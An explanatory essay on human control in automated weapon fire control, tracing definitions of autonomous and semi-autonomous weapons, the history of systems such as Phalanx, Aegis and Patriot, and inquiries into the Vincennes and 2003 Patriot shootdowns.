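# Human control and understanding in AI-enabled weapon targeting and fire control

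## What does it mean to close a fire control loop?

Fire control is the sensing, calculation and aiming that make a weapon hit a chosen target. The first fire-control systems were built for warships. By the early twentieth century, naval guns had such long range and ships moved so fast that a target might travel several ship lengths while the shell was in the air, and no gunner could aim by eye. Navies began using rangefinders and mechanical calculators, and later radar and electronic computers. Missile batteries, tanks, aircraft and small drones now use fire control too. Armed forces have begun to add artificial intelligence to it, chiefly software trained on examples to recognise objects in pictures and other sensor data.

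In a fire control loop, a crew or a machine detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, aims, fires and checks the result. If the target is still there, the cycle starts again. A machine closes the loop when it can run the whole cycle without human action. Soldiers also speak of the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to assessing the attack, which may involve many people in different places.

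### The steps, on one ship

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles, is a good example because everything happens in one place. It entered service in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the gun as going through every step from search to kill assessment without operator input during the engagement (a single use of a weapon against a single target).

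First the radar has to detect an echo that stands out from the waves and the rain. One echo gives little more than a direction and a distance. A series of echoes from the same object lets the computer build a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity.

Identifying the object is the difficult part. Radar measures its position and motion, from which a person or machine must infer whether it is a missile, a friendly jet or an airliner. Height, speed and heading help, as does IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. But neither an airliner nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder will give the military reply.

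The next step is deciding whether to attack. In an automatic mode, the computer does this by checking the track against a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as marking something it may attack. For a ship's gun, the profile might be a few limits on speed and course. The gun then aims at where the missile will be when the shells arrive. If the shells take 1.5 seconds to arrive and the missile is crossing the line of fire at 300 metres per second, the gun must point 450 metres ahead of it. After the gun fires, the radar shows whether the missile has broken up or is still coming, and the cycle stops or repeats.

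### Two loops, one inside the other

People who argue about "the loop" often have different loops in mind. Within the sequence on the ship, a fast inner loop keeps the weapon pointed at a target already chosen. Many times a second, the computer compares where the gun is pointing with where it should point, sends a correction to the motors and measures again. A homing missile steers in much the same way by adjusting its fins. Engineers can do a great deal with the inner loop because the pointing error is measurable, a smaller error is better, and a day on a test range will show how well the machine performs.

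The outer loop selects the target and decides whether to attack it. It has no such number, because no sensor measures hostile intent or whether the men in a truck are soldiers. If the outer loop selects an airliner by mistake, the gun can kill everyone on board even though its inner loop is tracking perfectly.

Machines closed the inner loop long ago. From 1943, Allied anti-aircraft batteries used a radar that tracked aircraft automatically and an electronic computer that calculated how far ahead to aim. Today's dispute is almost entirely about the outer loop.

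In its automatic mode, Phalanx also closes the outer loop, so even older systems did not always leave the decision to fire to a person. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers mundane equipment that has existed for decades. But the older systems had an easier task because, as Sari observes, their targets were mainly enemy missiles and military aircraft, in surroundings where civilians were mostly absent. He expects machine learning to extend autonomous attack to more kinds of targets and places. If he is right, experience with the older systems on the open sea does not settle much about using autonomous weapons in a city street.

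### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and advisory

The most widely quoted definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is "intended to only engage" single targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

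A specific group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks or one flight of aircraft. A general class of targets does not count, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. If an operator marks one tank on a screen and a missile follows it to impact, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends a drone to a valley to attack any tank of a given model, the drone is autonomous because it chooses which tank to attack.

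Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which is steering through the last part of the flight. It can use AI for all of these functions. The operator has to keep only the decision about which individual targets or specific groups to engage.

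The word "intended" also makes a weapon's category depend on how it is used, not only on how it is built. Some missiles fly to an area and only then switch on a seeker, which locks on to what it finds. The Department of Defense classes these as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view at that moment. Without such procedures, the same missile would be classed as autonomous, so inspecting the hardware can't show which category it belongs to. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although the weapons could operate autonomously.

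Two details of the directive's wording have caused confusion. The 2023 version shortened the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator", but Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the new text's glossary defines an operator as a person. The directive also treats a weapon as autonomous even when somebody is watching it. Its sub-category of operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems covers designs that let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

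These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

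A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve and does not itself apply force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote elaborate decision trees by hand; developers now train models on data instead. The paper places the software in Colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Decision-support systems help with observing and orienting when they turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and with deciding when they generate and rank courses of action, but they leave the acting to others. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that gathers data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Its vision models identify and follow objects such as vehicles, and Palantir claims that it can alert an operator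 when a condition the operator has set is met.

Whether such software should count as a weapon is disputed. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that it sometimes should in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They say the lethal decision is moving out of the drone and into the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike. A definition limited to the munition would exempt that software from the testing and accountability that the directive is meant to impose. Sari distinguishes decision-support systems from weapons because weapons law applies to instruments that injure and destroy, while these systems produce assessments, with at least one layer of human decision between their output and any use of force.

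The two positions are closer than they look. Sari's distinction holds as long as a person actually decides on each strike. If that person is removed and the software is connected to the launchers, the combination selects and engages targets without an operator, which makes it autonomous by the directive's own test. The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons seems to have had such combinations in mind when drafting his June 2026 text, which Sari quotes and which describes "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components". The hard case is an operator who only confirms what the machine has proposed, which Sari concedes may happen with some automated tools. A person is still formally involved, and the definitions do not account for how little that person decides.

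### In, on and out of the loop

The same weapons are also classified by the operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop it. With the human out of the loop, a person can do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is convenient but unofficial. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

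The distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" matters when the operator does nothing, for example because they are distracted, unsure or cut off by jamming. A weapon with an operator in the loop then holds its fire, while one with an operator on the loop shoots.

But the labels describe who may act, not what that person knows. For example, two officers may both be in the loop because each must approve before anything fires. One has followed a track for a minute, knows that no airliner should be near, has tried the radio and has seen the object turn towards the ship. The other has a button and a line on a screen that reads "hostile, 94%". Only the first knows enough to disagree with the machine. An officer on the loop who chose the area and hour of the operation, and checked beforehand who else would be there, may well understand more than the second officer.

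Diplomats and campaigners have tried to fill this gap with "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires people to understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague and draws attention to the wrong aspects of the human role. It proposes "mindful" instead, to emphasize deliberate, conscious judgment. The criticism seems fair, but mindfulness may not be any easier to write into a specification.

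The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that no fixed level could suit every weapon, every kind of warfare and every function within a weapon. On this view, judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander can exercise much of this judgment before activating the weapon. How much must be exercised that early depends on how much time is available.

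### A time budget

The figures that follow are an illustration in round numbers. They describe no particular missile or ship.

A radar first detects an incoming missile at 25 kilometres. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 83 seconds, and at 850 metres per second in about 29. The crew cannot spend all of that thinking. Suppose the computer needs 5 seconds to build a reliable track. Suppose also that the ship's interceptor must meet the missile no closer than 5 kilometres away, and averages 1,000 metres per second, so that it needs 5 seconds to get there. The time left for a human decision is then

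(detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time − tracking time.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 83.3 s | 29.4 s |
| Detection until the missile is 5 km away | 66.7 s | 23.5 s |
| After deducting the interceptor's flight | 61.7 s | 18.5 s |
| After deducting tracking | 56.7 s | 13.5 s |

An officer with nearly a minute has time to try the radio and ask a colleague, while thirteen seconds is enough to read a display and react to it, provided the officer was already looking.

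This allows for only one shot. A careful crew would like to fire, see whether the interceptor hit, and fire again if it missed. If checking takes 3 seconds, the crew still has about 46 seconds to think before the first launch against the slower missile. Against the faster one, it would have to launch the first interceptor less than 4 seconds after detection, before the track is complete, so a crew that wants time to judge has to give up the second shot.

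When several missiles arrive at once, an officer has even less time for each. If four of the fast missiles arrive together and one officer takes them in turn, the officer has a little over 3 seconds for each. The Department of Defense addresses this situation by treating the defence of crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" as a separate case.

By the same calculation, doubling the interceptor's speed adds 2.5 seconds to the time available. Doubling the radar's detection distance adds 29 seconds against the fast missile and 83 against the slow one. Otherwise the captain has to do the thinking beforehand, when deciding whether to allow automatic fire, in which directions and against what target profile. There may be hours to make those decisions, but nobody knows at that point which object will appear.

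Most targets allow more time than a missile does. A rocket launcher on a truck may stay put for minutes, and NATO has an abbreviated procedure for such cases, called dynamic targeting. A fixed building leaves days to decide, and for such targets NATO uses deliberate targeting, which Sari sets out stage by stage. Staff propose a target, compile a description of it, check how accurate and current the intelligence is, review whether it is a lawful military objective, rank it against others and submit it for approval. The unit that carries out the attack must still confirm that it has the right object. Software can speed up nearly all of this, and there may be good reasons to want it faster, but the argument from missile speed does not apply here. If a headquarters approves an attack on a building in under a minute, the reason may be a long list of targets or an impatient commander, but not that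 the building might move.

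## How was fire control automated before machine learning?

Fire control was first automated for moving targets. By the 1930s, armies defending against bombers faced the aiming problem that navies already knew from long-range gunnery. They gave their anti-aircraft batteries directors, machines that calculate where to point a gun so that the shell and the aircraft reach the same place at the same time. Later systems automated more of the fire control loop, and each left people with different decisions to make, some in the last seconds and some weeks ahead.

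### The prediction problem

Suppose an aircraft crosses the line of fire 4 kilometres away at 150 metres per second. Ignoring drag, a shell travelling at 800 metres per second takes 5 seconds to cover that distance. The aircraft moves 750 metres in that time, so the gun has to point that far ahead of it.

That answer is slightly wrong, because the point 750 metres ahead is farther from the gun than the aircraft was. The distance is √(4,000² + 750²), or about 4,070 metres, and the shell takes 5.09 seconds to cover it. By then the aircraft has moved 763 metres. Repeating the calculation changes the result by less than a metre. Directors made this correction continuously by feeding the shell's flight time back into the prediction.

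The directors' arithmetic also relied on the assumption that the pilot would hold a straight course at the same height and speed. If the pilot begins a moderate turn as the gun fires, with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, the aircraft is about 120 metres from the predicted point when the shell arrives. A better computer would not have helped, because the turn had not started when the shell left the barrel.

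Small measurement errors grow in the same way. A director calculates speed from changes in position, so a 10-metre error between two positions taken a second apart makes the speed wrong by 10 metres per second and the aim wrong by 50 metres after 5 seconds. Averaging many measurements reduces the error, but the average describes what the aircraft was doing slightly earlier. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering, shows how wartime engineers struggled with this trade-off once they connected radar to directors.

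The early directors needed a lot of human labour. Some soldiers followed the aircraft through telescopes while others turned handwheels to keep one pointer matched to another. Mindell calls these operators "human servomechanisms", as they did the work of a motor that corrects its own position. They had little to decide, since officers chose the aircraft, judged whether it was hostile and gave the order to fire.

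### Radar, computer and fuze

In 1940, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed a director that would calculate with voltages instead of gears. The US Army adopted it as the M9 in early 1942. The M9 converted the aircraft's direction, elevation and distance into a position in three dimensions. It then measured how fast each coordinate was changing, multiplied each rate by the shell's flight time and added the result to the current position. Finally, it converted the predicted position back into angles for the gun and a time setting for the fuze. Motors turned the guns to those angles.

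The SCR-584 radar, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory, automated the tracking of aircraft. With earlier sets, an operator turned a handwheel to keep a marker on the right echo. The new radar swept its beam in a small circle around the antenna's axis 30 times a second. When the aircraft was on the axis, the echo was equally strong throughout the circle. When the aircraft drifted left, the echo strengthened each time the beam pointed left, and motors turned the antenna until the difference disappeared. The radar could track to a twentieth of a degree, which is about 3.5 metres at 4 kilometres.

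The remaining problem was timing the detonation. A shell with an ordinary time fuze burst after a preset interval, and at 800 metres per second an error of a tenth of a second moved the burst by 80 metres. The proximity fuze used a miniature radar in the shell to set off the explosive when the target was close. The gun still had to send the shell near the aircraft, but the timing of the burst no longer depended on the prediction.

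The V-1 flying bombs that Germany began launching at London in the summer of 1944 were almost ideal targets for the three devices. A V-1 flew at about 170 metres per second and had no pilot, so it held the steady course that the M9's predictions relied on. According to Mindell, the automated guns shot down 343 V-1s from 18 June to 17 July, 10% of the attack. From then until the end of August they shot down 1,286, or 34%.

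Automation was only one reason for the improvement. In the first month the batteries stood in a ring south of London, and crews could fire only if they had positively identified the target and no British fighter was chasing it. In mid-July the army moved the batteries to the coast and let crews fire without restriction over the Channel. The move probably mattered a great deal, because it let commanders settle most of the identification problem by choosing where the guns could fire, instead of leaving it to each crew. Mindell also credits engineers from the Radiation Laboratory, who went from battery to battery tuning the equipment and training crews.

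Crews still selected targets and switched between radar and telescopes when aircraft flew close together or echoes from the ground interfered. A team that included Bell engineers toured the batteries that summer and found that this work demanded unreasonable concentration. In 1945 Ivan Getting, a physicist who had helped to design the radar, argued to the US Navy that a machine should do more of the work because people guessed wrongly, lost their composure in battle, reacted slowly and could not use all the data. Mindell, however, thinks that much of the trouble arose because separate organisations had designed the radar and the computer, which left the operators to make the two work together.

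### Guns and missiles at sea

Unlike the M9, the Phalanx ship's gun can measure its own misses. It has one radar for searching and another for tracking. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it tracks both the incoming target and its own outgoing shells, and uses both to correct its aim. If a burst passes two metres behind the missile, for example, the gun shifts its aim two metres forward while still firing.

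The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, and a magazine of 1,550 rounds. The gun can therefore fire continuously for only about 21 seconds, and shooting at false alarms will soon empty it.

In automatic mode, an operator can override Phalanx, but the captain's main decision is whether to switch that mode on. In manual mode, the computer still finds and evaluates the target and recommends firing, but the operator fires.

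The Navy later wanted Phalanx to deal with helicopters, drones and small fast boats as well. These are harder to judge by speed and course, since a fishing boat and an attacking boat may move similarly. The version that first went to sea in 1999 added a camera. Its control stations let operators identify targets visually before an engagement, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's maker, RTX.

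Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A computer element called Command and Decision connects the radar to the weapons. The crew programs this element with "doctrine statements", which *Fire Control Systems*, a naval training text, explains define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions.

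The conditions use a few properties of the object. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) lists position, course, speed, identity, IFF reply, and whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water. A rule can also use the closest point of approach, which is the distance at which the object will pass the ship if it holds its course. For an object 20 kilometres away whose course is 3 degrees off the line to the ship, that is 20 × sin 3°, or about 1 kilometre.

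Here is an invented rule, with three invented objects to test it on. If every condition holds, the system may engage.

| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Friendly jet, broken transponder |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly IFF reply | No reply | No reply | No reply |
| Faster than 250 m/s | 300 m/s | 240 m/s | 280 m/s |
| Lower than 300 m | 15 m | 10,000 m | 150 m |
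| Will pass within 2 km | 0.1 km | 1 km | 0.5 km |
| Rule allows engagement | Yes | No | Yes |

The rule excludes the airliner because of its height and speed. It wrongly classes the friendly jet as a threat, even though the computer has measured everything correctly. A crew can find this problem in advance by reading the rule, and might add a corridor for returning aircraft. But an enemy missile could also fly through that corridor.

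Before a deployment, Aegis crews obtain the characteristics of likely threats and write the system's rules to match. They are supposed to revise the rules when the ship moves to another region. With suitable rules and the launchers enabled, the system can go from detection to launch while people only watch. Montgomery, a naval officer, reports that the US Navy does not normally use it that way. Crews write rules that stop the system before it fires, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the launchers. The commanding officer is expected to decide whether to fire.

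Montgomery considers this increasingly dangerous. Her thesis opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that has its switch off and gets less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles. Requiring approval in such a case would get the ship sunk. But her interviews with Aegis operators show why crews keep the approval step. The operators did not fully understand how the rules interacted, and they knew that coastlines and disturbed air can make a radar report contacts that do not exist.

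Even simple rules can interact this way. One rule might label any low, fast object from a certain direction as hostile, while another engages anything labelled hostile within 20 kilometres. Each looks sensible to the person who wrote it, but together they can make the system attack a friendly jet that fits the first rule. Removing human approval would take away one chance to notice this, though an officer with five seconds to decide is unlikely to notice it.

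### Torpedoes and a mine that waits

Homing torpedoes can find their targets by sound instead of radar. The American Mark 24, which entered service in 1943, carried hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its body and steered towards the side where the sound was louder. If no sound was loud enough, it circled. The aircrew chose where and when to drop it, and had no control over it after that.

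In the same year, Germany introduced a torpedo that homed on the sound of escort ships' propellers. It could also home on the submarine that fired it, so German crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after launch. Allied ships began towing noisemakers, and the torpedoes homed on those instead. Weapons that measure only one thing are easy to build but also easy to fool. Many later torpedoes trail a thin wire back to the submarine, which lets the crew redirect the weapon or choose another target while it runs.

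The human decision was furthest from the attack in CAPTOR (short for encapsulated torpedo), a mine the US Navy used from the late 1970s. It lay anchored in deep water with a Mark 46 torpedo inside. Hydrophones picked up passing vessels, and the electronics compared their sound with that of a submarine. If the sounds matched, the mine released the torpedo, which homed on the target. Surface ships did not set it off.

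No one monitored a CAPTOR mine or approved its attacks. Planners chose where and for how long it would operate, perhaps weeks before a submarine arrived, and had to keep their own submarines away. It would meet the Department of Defense's current definition of an autonomous weapon, but the department's directive treats mines separately. Its target profile was still quite narrow, and hardly anything civilian in deep water sounds like a military submarine.

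### Homing missiles

A shell has to go where the director predicted. A homing missile can keep correcting, and many do so with a rule called proportional navigation:

missile's turning rate = N × rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates.

The missile turns N times as fast as its line of sight to the target rotates, where N is a fixed number, usually between 3 and 5. If the line rotates at 1 degree per second and N is 4, the missile turns at 4 degrees per second. Sailors know the principle behind this rule, which is that two ships will collide if they get closer while the compass bearing from one to the other stays the same. The missile therefore turns until the line of sight stops rotating, and turns again when the target swerves and the line starts to rotate. In its simplest form, the rule does not require predicting where the target will be.

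Missiles differ in how much they depend on the launcher after firing. In semi-active radar homing, a radar on the ship or aircraft illuminates the target and the missile steers towards the reflection. Aegis ships fire missiles of this type. The crew has to keep the radar on the target until impact, and can usually make the missile miss by switching it off. An active missile carries its own radar transmitter and a heat-seeking missile needs none, so both can be fire-and-forget, meaning that they need no further guidance from the crew once they have locked on to a target.

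In 1945, US aircraft used a radar-guided glide bomb called the Bat. A crew member picked out a ship's echo before releasing the bomb, which then steered itself. *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a history from the American standards institute NIST, calls the Bat the first combat success with a fully automatic guided missile.

A soldier using the Javelin anti-tank missile, which reached US troops in the 1990s, frames a vehicle in a thermal sight before firing. The missile then follows that part of the picture by comparing each new image with the last. It does not have to classify the vehicle, because the soldier has already done so, and it will track a bus just as well if the soldier has framed one.

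The crew's decision is less specific when a missile locks on only after launch. A crew can fire the Harpoon anti-ship missile along a bearing, with its radar off until it nears the area where they expect the target. For example, a missile flying 100 kilometres at roughly 240 metres per second takes nearly 7 minutes to arrive, and a ship moving at 15 metres per second (about 29 knots) can travel more than 6 kilometres in that time. The seeker then has to search a circle about 12 kilometres across, which may contain other ships. By firing, the crew judges that any ship the seeker is likely to find there will be the enemy, which can be reasonable in mid-ocean but reckless in a shipping lane.

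### Air defence on land

The US Army began using Patriot, a radar-guided air defence missile system, in 1984. In semi-automatic mode it identifies and ranks targets, but an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s designed to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, asked an engineer from the main contractor where its engagement rules had come from, and the engineer said they were adapted from Safeguard's. Once people had given Safeguard permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle.

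This was reasonable for Safeguard. It was meant to stop a nuclear attack in a region where there was little else to hit, and failing to fire could mean losing a city. Patriot works in lower, crowded airspace, where classification mistakes are more likely and shooting down a friendly aircraft is itself a disaster. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they work poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations. He also objects that automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the computer's choices short of stopping the engagement.

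The Army at first instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to handle each step. Hawley accepts that defending against ballistic missiles requires more automation, but he argues that the Army left the war too confident in automatic mode and did not prepare crews to supervise it. Patriot units later shot down friendly aircraft.

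Rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds are easier to judge by their motion. Once fired, an unguided mortar round is subject only to gravity, drag and wind, so a computer can work out the rest of its path from radar measurements of the first part. The US Army protected bases with a land version of Phalanx. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes how the associated fire-control software predicts the round's path, ranks the threats, sounds alarms and cues the gun. The prediction also shows where the round will land. Israel's Iron Dome, which uses interceptor missiles, holds fire when a rocket is heading for open ground.

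A mortar round is unlikely to be confused with an airliner, but other aircraft may be flying behind it. People must therefore keep friendly aircraft clear or stop the gun when one enters the line of fire. Shells that miss fall into the water at sea but could hit houses around a base, so the land version of the gun fires ammunition that destroys itself in the air.

Active protection systems on vehicles have the least time of all to react. Trophy, which Israel put on its tanks in 2009, uses small radars to detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile. Its computer calculates whether the weapon will hit the vehicle and, if so, when to fire a burst of metal projectiles at it. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds. A person waiting for a light to come on needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response.

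No crew member can meaningfully approve that shot. The crew can only decide whether to turn the system on, and commanders can keep their own infantry away from the vehicle. The main rule for when to fire can be simple. Russia's Arena system, for example, responds to objects approaching at roughly 70 to 700 metres per second, which excludes birds and most rifle bullets.

### Written rules and few measurements

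People wrote the rules for all of these machines, either at the factory or on board. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts these machines with trained models. An investigator can look for the condition in a written rule that let a wrong target through and change it. Naval engineers tried to make such changes easier. *Combat System Application of Change‐Tolerant Technology* (2008) examined using a rules engine, software that keeps the rules apart from the rest of the program, in two Navy combat systems. Even when people can read each rule, they may not foresee what all the rules will do together, as the Aegis operators found.

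The rules mostly used speed, heading, height, echo strength, heat or sound. Such rules work well when the target behaves like nothing else nearby. Very few civilian objects fly 15 metres above the sea at 300 metres per second, so a rule can treat that combination of speed and height as a sign of hostility. These measurements do not help to tell soldiers from civilians, but designers could mostly ignore that problem at sea, in the sky and in the last few metres in front of a tank.

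Armed forces also tended to allow the most automation against targets with nobody inside. When Trophy destroys a rocket or Phalanx destroys a missile, the interception itself kills no crew. Against aircraft, the US Navy and at first the US Army preferred a person to approve the shot. Torpedoes, CAPTOR and some anti-ship missiles were exceptions because they could select a crewed vessel with nobody watching. Their safety depended on how well someone had judged, before launch, which vessels would be in the area.

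## Why did crews of automated air defences shoot at the wrong aircraft?

Air defence crews have several times shot at aircraft that they should have protected or left alone. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq hit one British and one American jet. In 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two fighters returning to the carrier it was escorting. Official inquiries into these shootings make it possible to compare what the equipment measured with what the crews believed.

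### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The airliner was flying to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. Seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key, and two missiles killed everyone on the aircraft.

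The radar had worked well. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the flight from the radar data that the ship recorded on tape. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its airway, a corridor 20 miles wide, and its transponder kept sending a Mode III code, a kind of IFF reply that both civil and military aircraft use.

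The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter. About three minutes into the flight, the sailor responsible for identification received a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set the IFF equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless an operator moved it by hand. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by the weather. It appeared only once, or possibly twice, but by then the crew had entered the track as an F-14.

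A sailor also looked for the flight in the airline schedule and didn't find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

Then, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the operator serving as tactical information coordinator began wrongly reporting that it was descending at 1,000 feet per mile. At that rate, an aircraft that started down from 11,000 feet at 14 miles would have been at 6,000 feet at 9 miles. The tapes show Flight 655 above 13,000 feet at that distance, and the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing.

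The large screens in front of Captain Rogers showed each track's position, course, speed and label, but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared in a text readout on the individual consoles. Rogers did not usually read his, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. His air-warfare adviser also had the readout directly in front of him, but passed on the report of a descent without checking it against the readout. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted the adviser for this.

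Medical experts who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event misperceive information that does not fit. Several circumstances could have encouraged this. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, the aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, and one of the ship's guns had jammed during the battle. Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's post for operations in the Gulf. An inexperienced officer filled the vacancy, which left nobody well placed to double-check the reports.

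Rogers had about four minutes' warning of the aircraft. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide. But reading the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, would have taken much less than that.

The inquiry found no culpable conduct on board and concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. Its two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the correct altitude would probably not have changed the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and the ship had no proof that this one was harmless. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers's earlier restraint gives Crist's view some support. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had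 detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He might have waited again if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing.

Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. They may have assessed it more calmly because the Sides was not in the gun battle.

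Crist also ordered a correction to standing guidance that told ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 was assumed to be hostile from the start. Crowe noted that even without the F-14 report, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker. Rogers was watching the large screens, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to them.

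*Machine Failing* (2024) treats the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings as evidence that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents. The missing altitude fits that argument, but the Vincennes crew had the correct altitude available on several consoles, so poor design made the mistake easier to make but not inevitable.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. Patriot's software made the first mistake by classifying the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The rules then in force therefore permitted the battery to fire in self-defence.

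Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they told batteries to leave the software in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, who later assessed the shootings for the Army, describes how this failed to protect a US Navy F/A-18.

Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. It searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

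The two shootings killed three airmen. Hawley doubts that the crew in the second case ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias and says both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found wider problems. Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF that US and allied aircraft used, "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected. A battery might have little more than a link to its own battalion headquarters, and that link was sometimes weak. The board's full report is classified. Its public summary gives no timeline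 for either shot and says the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

The board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit this war. The system and its training were designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

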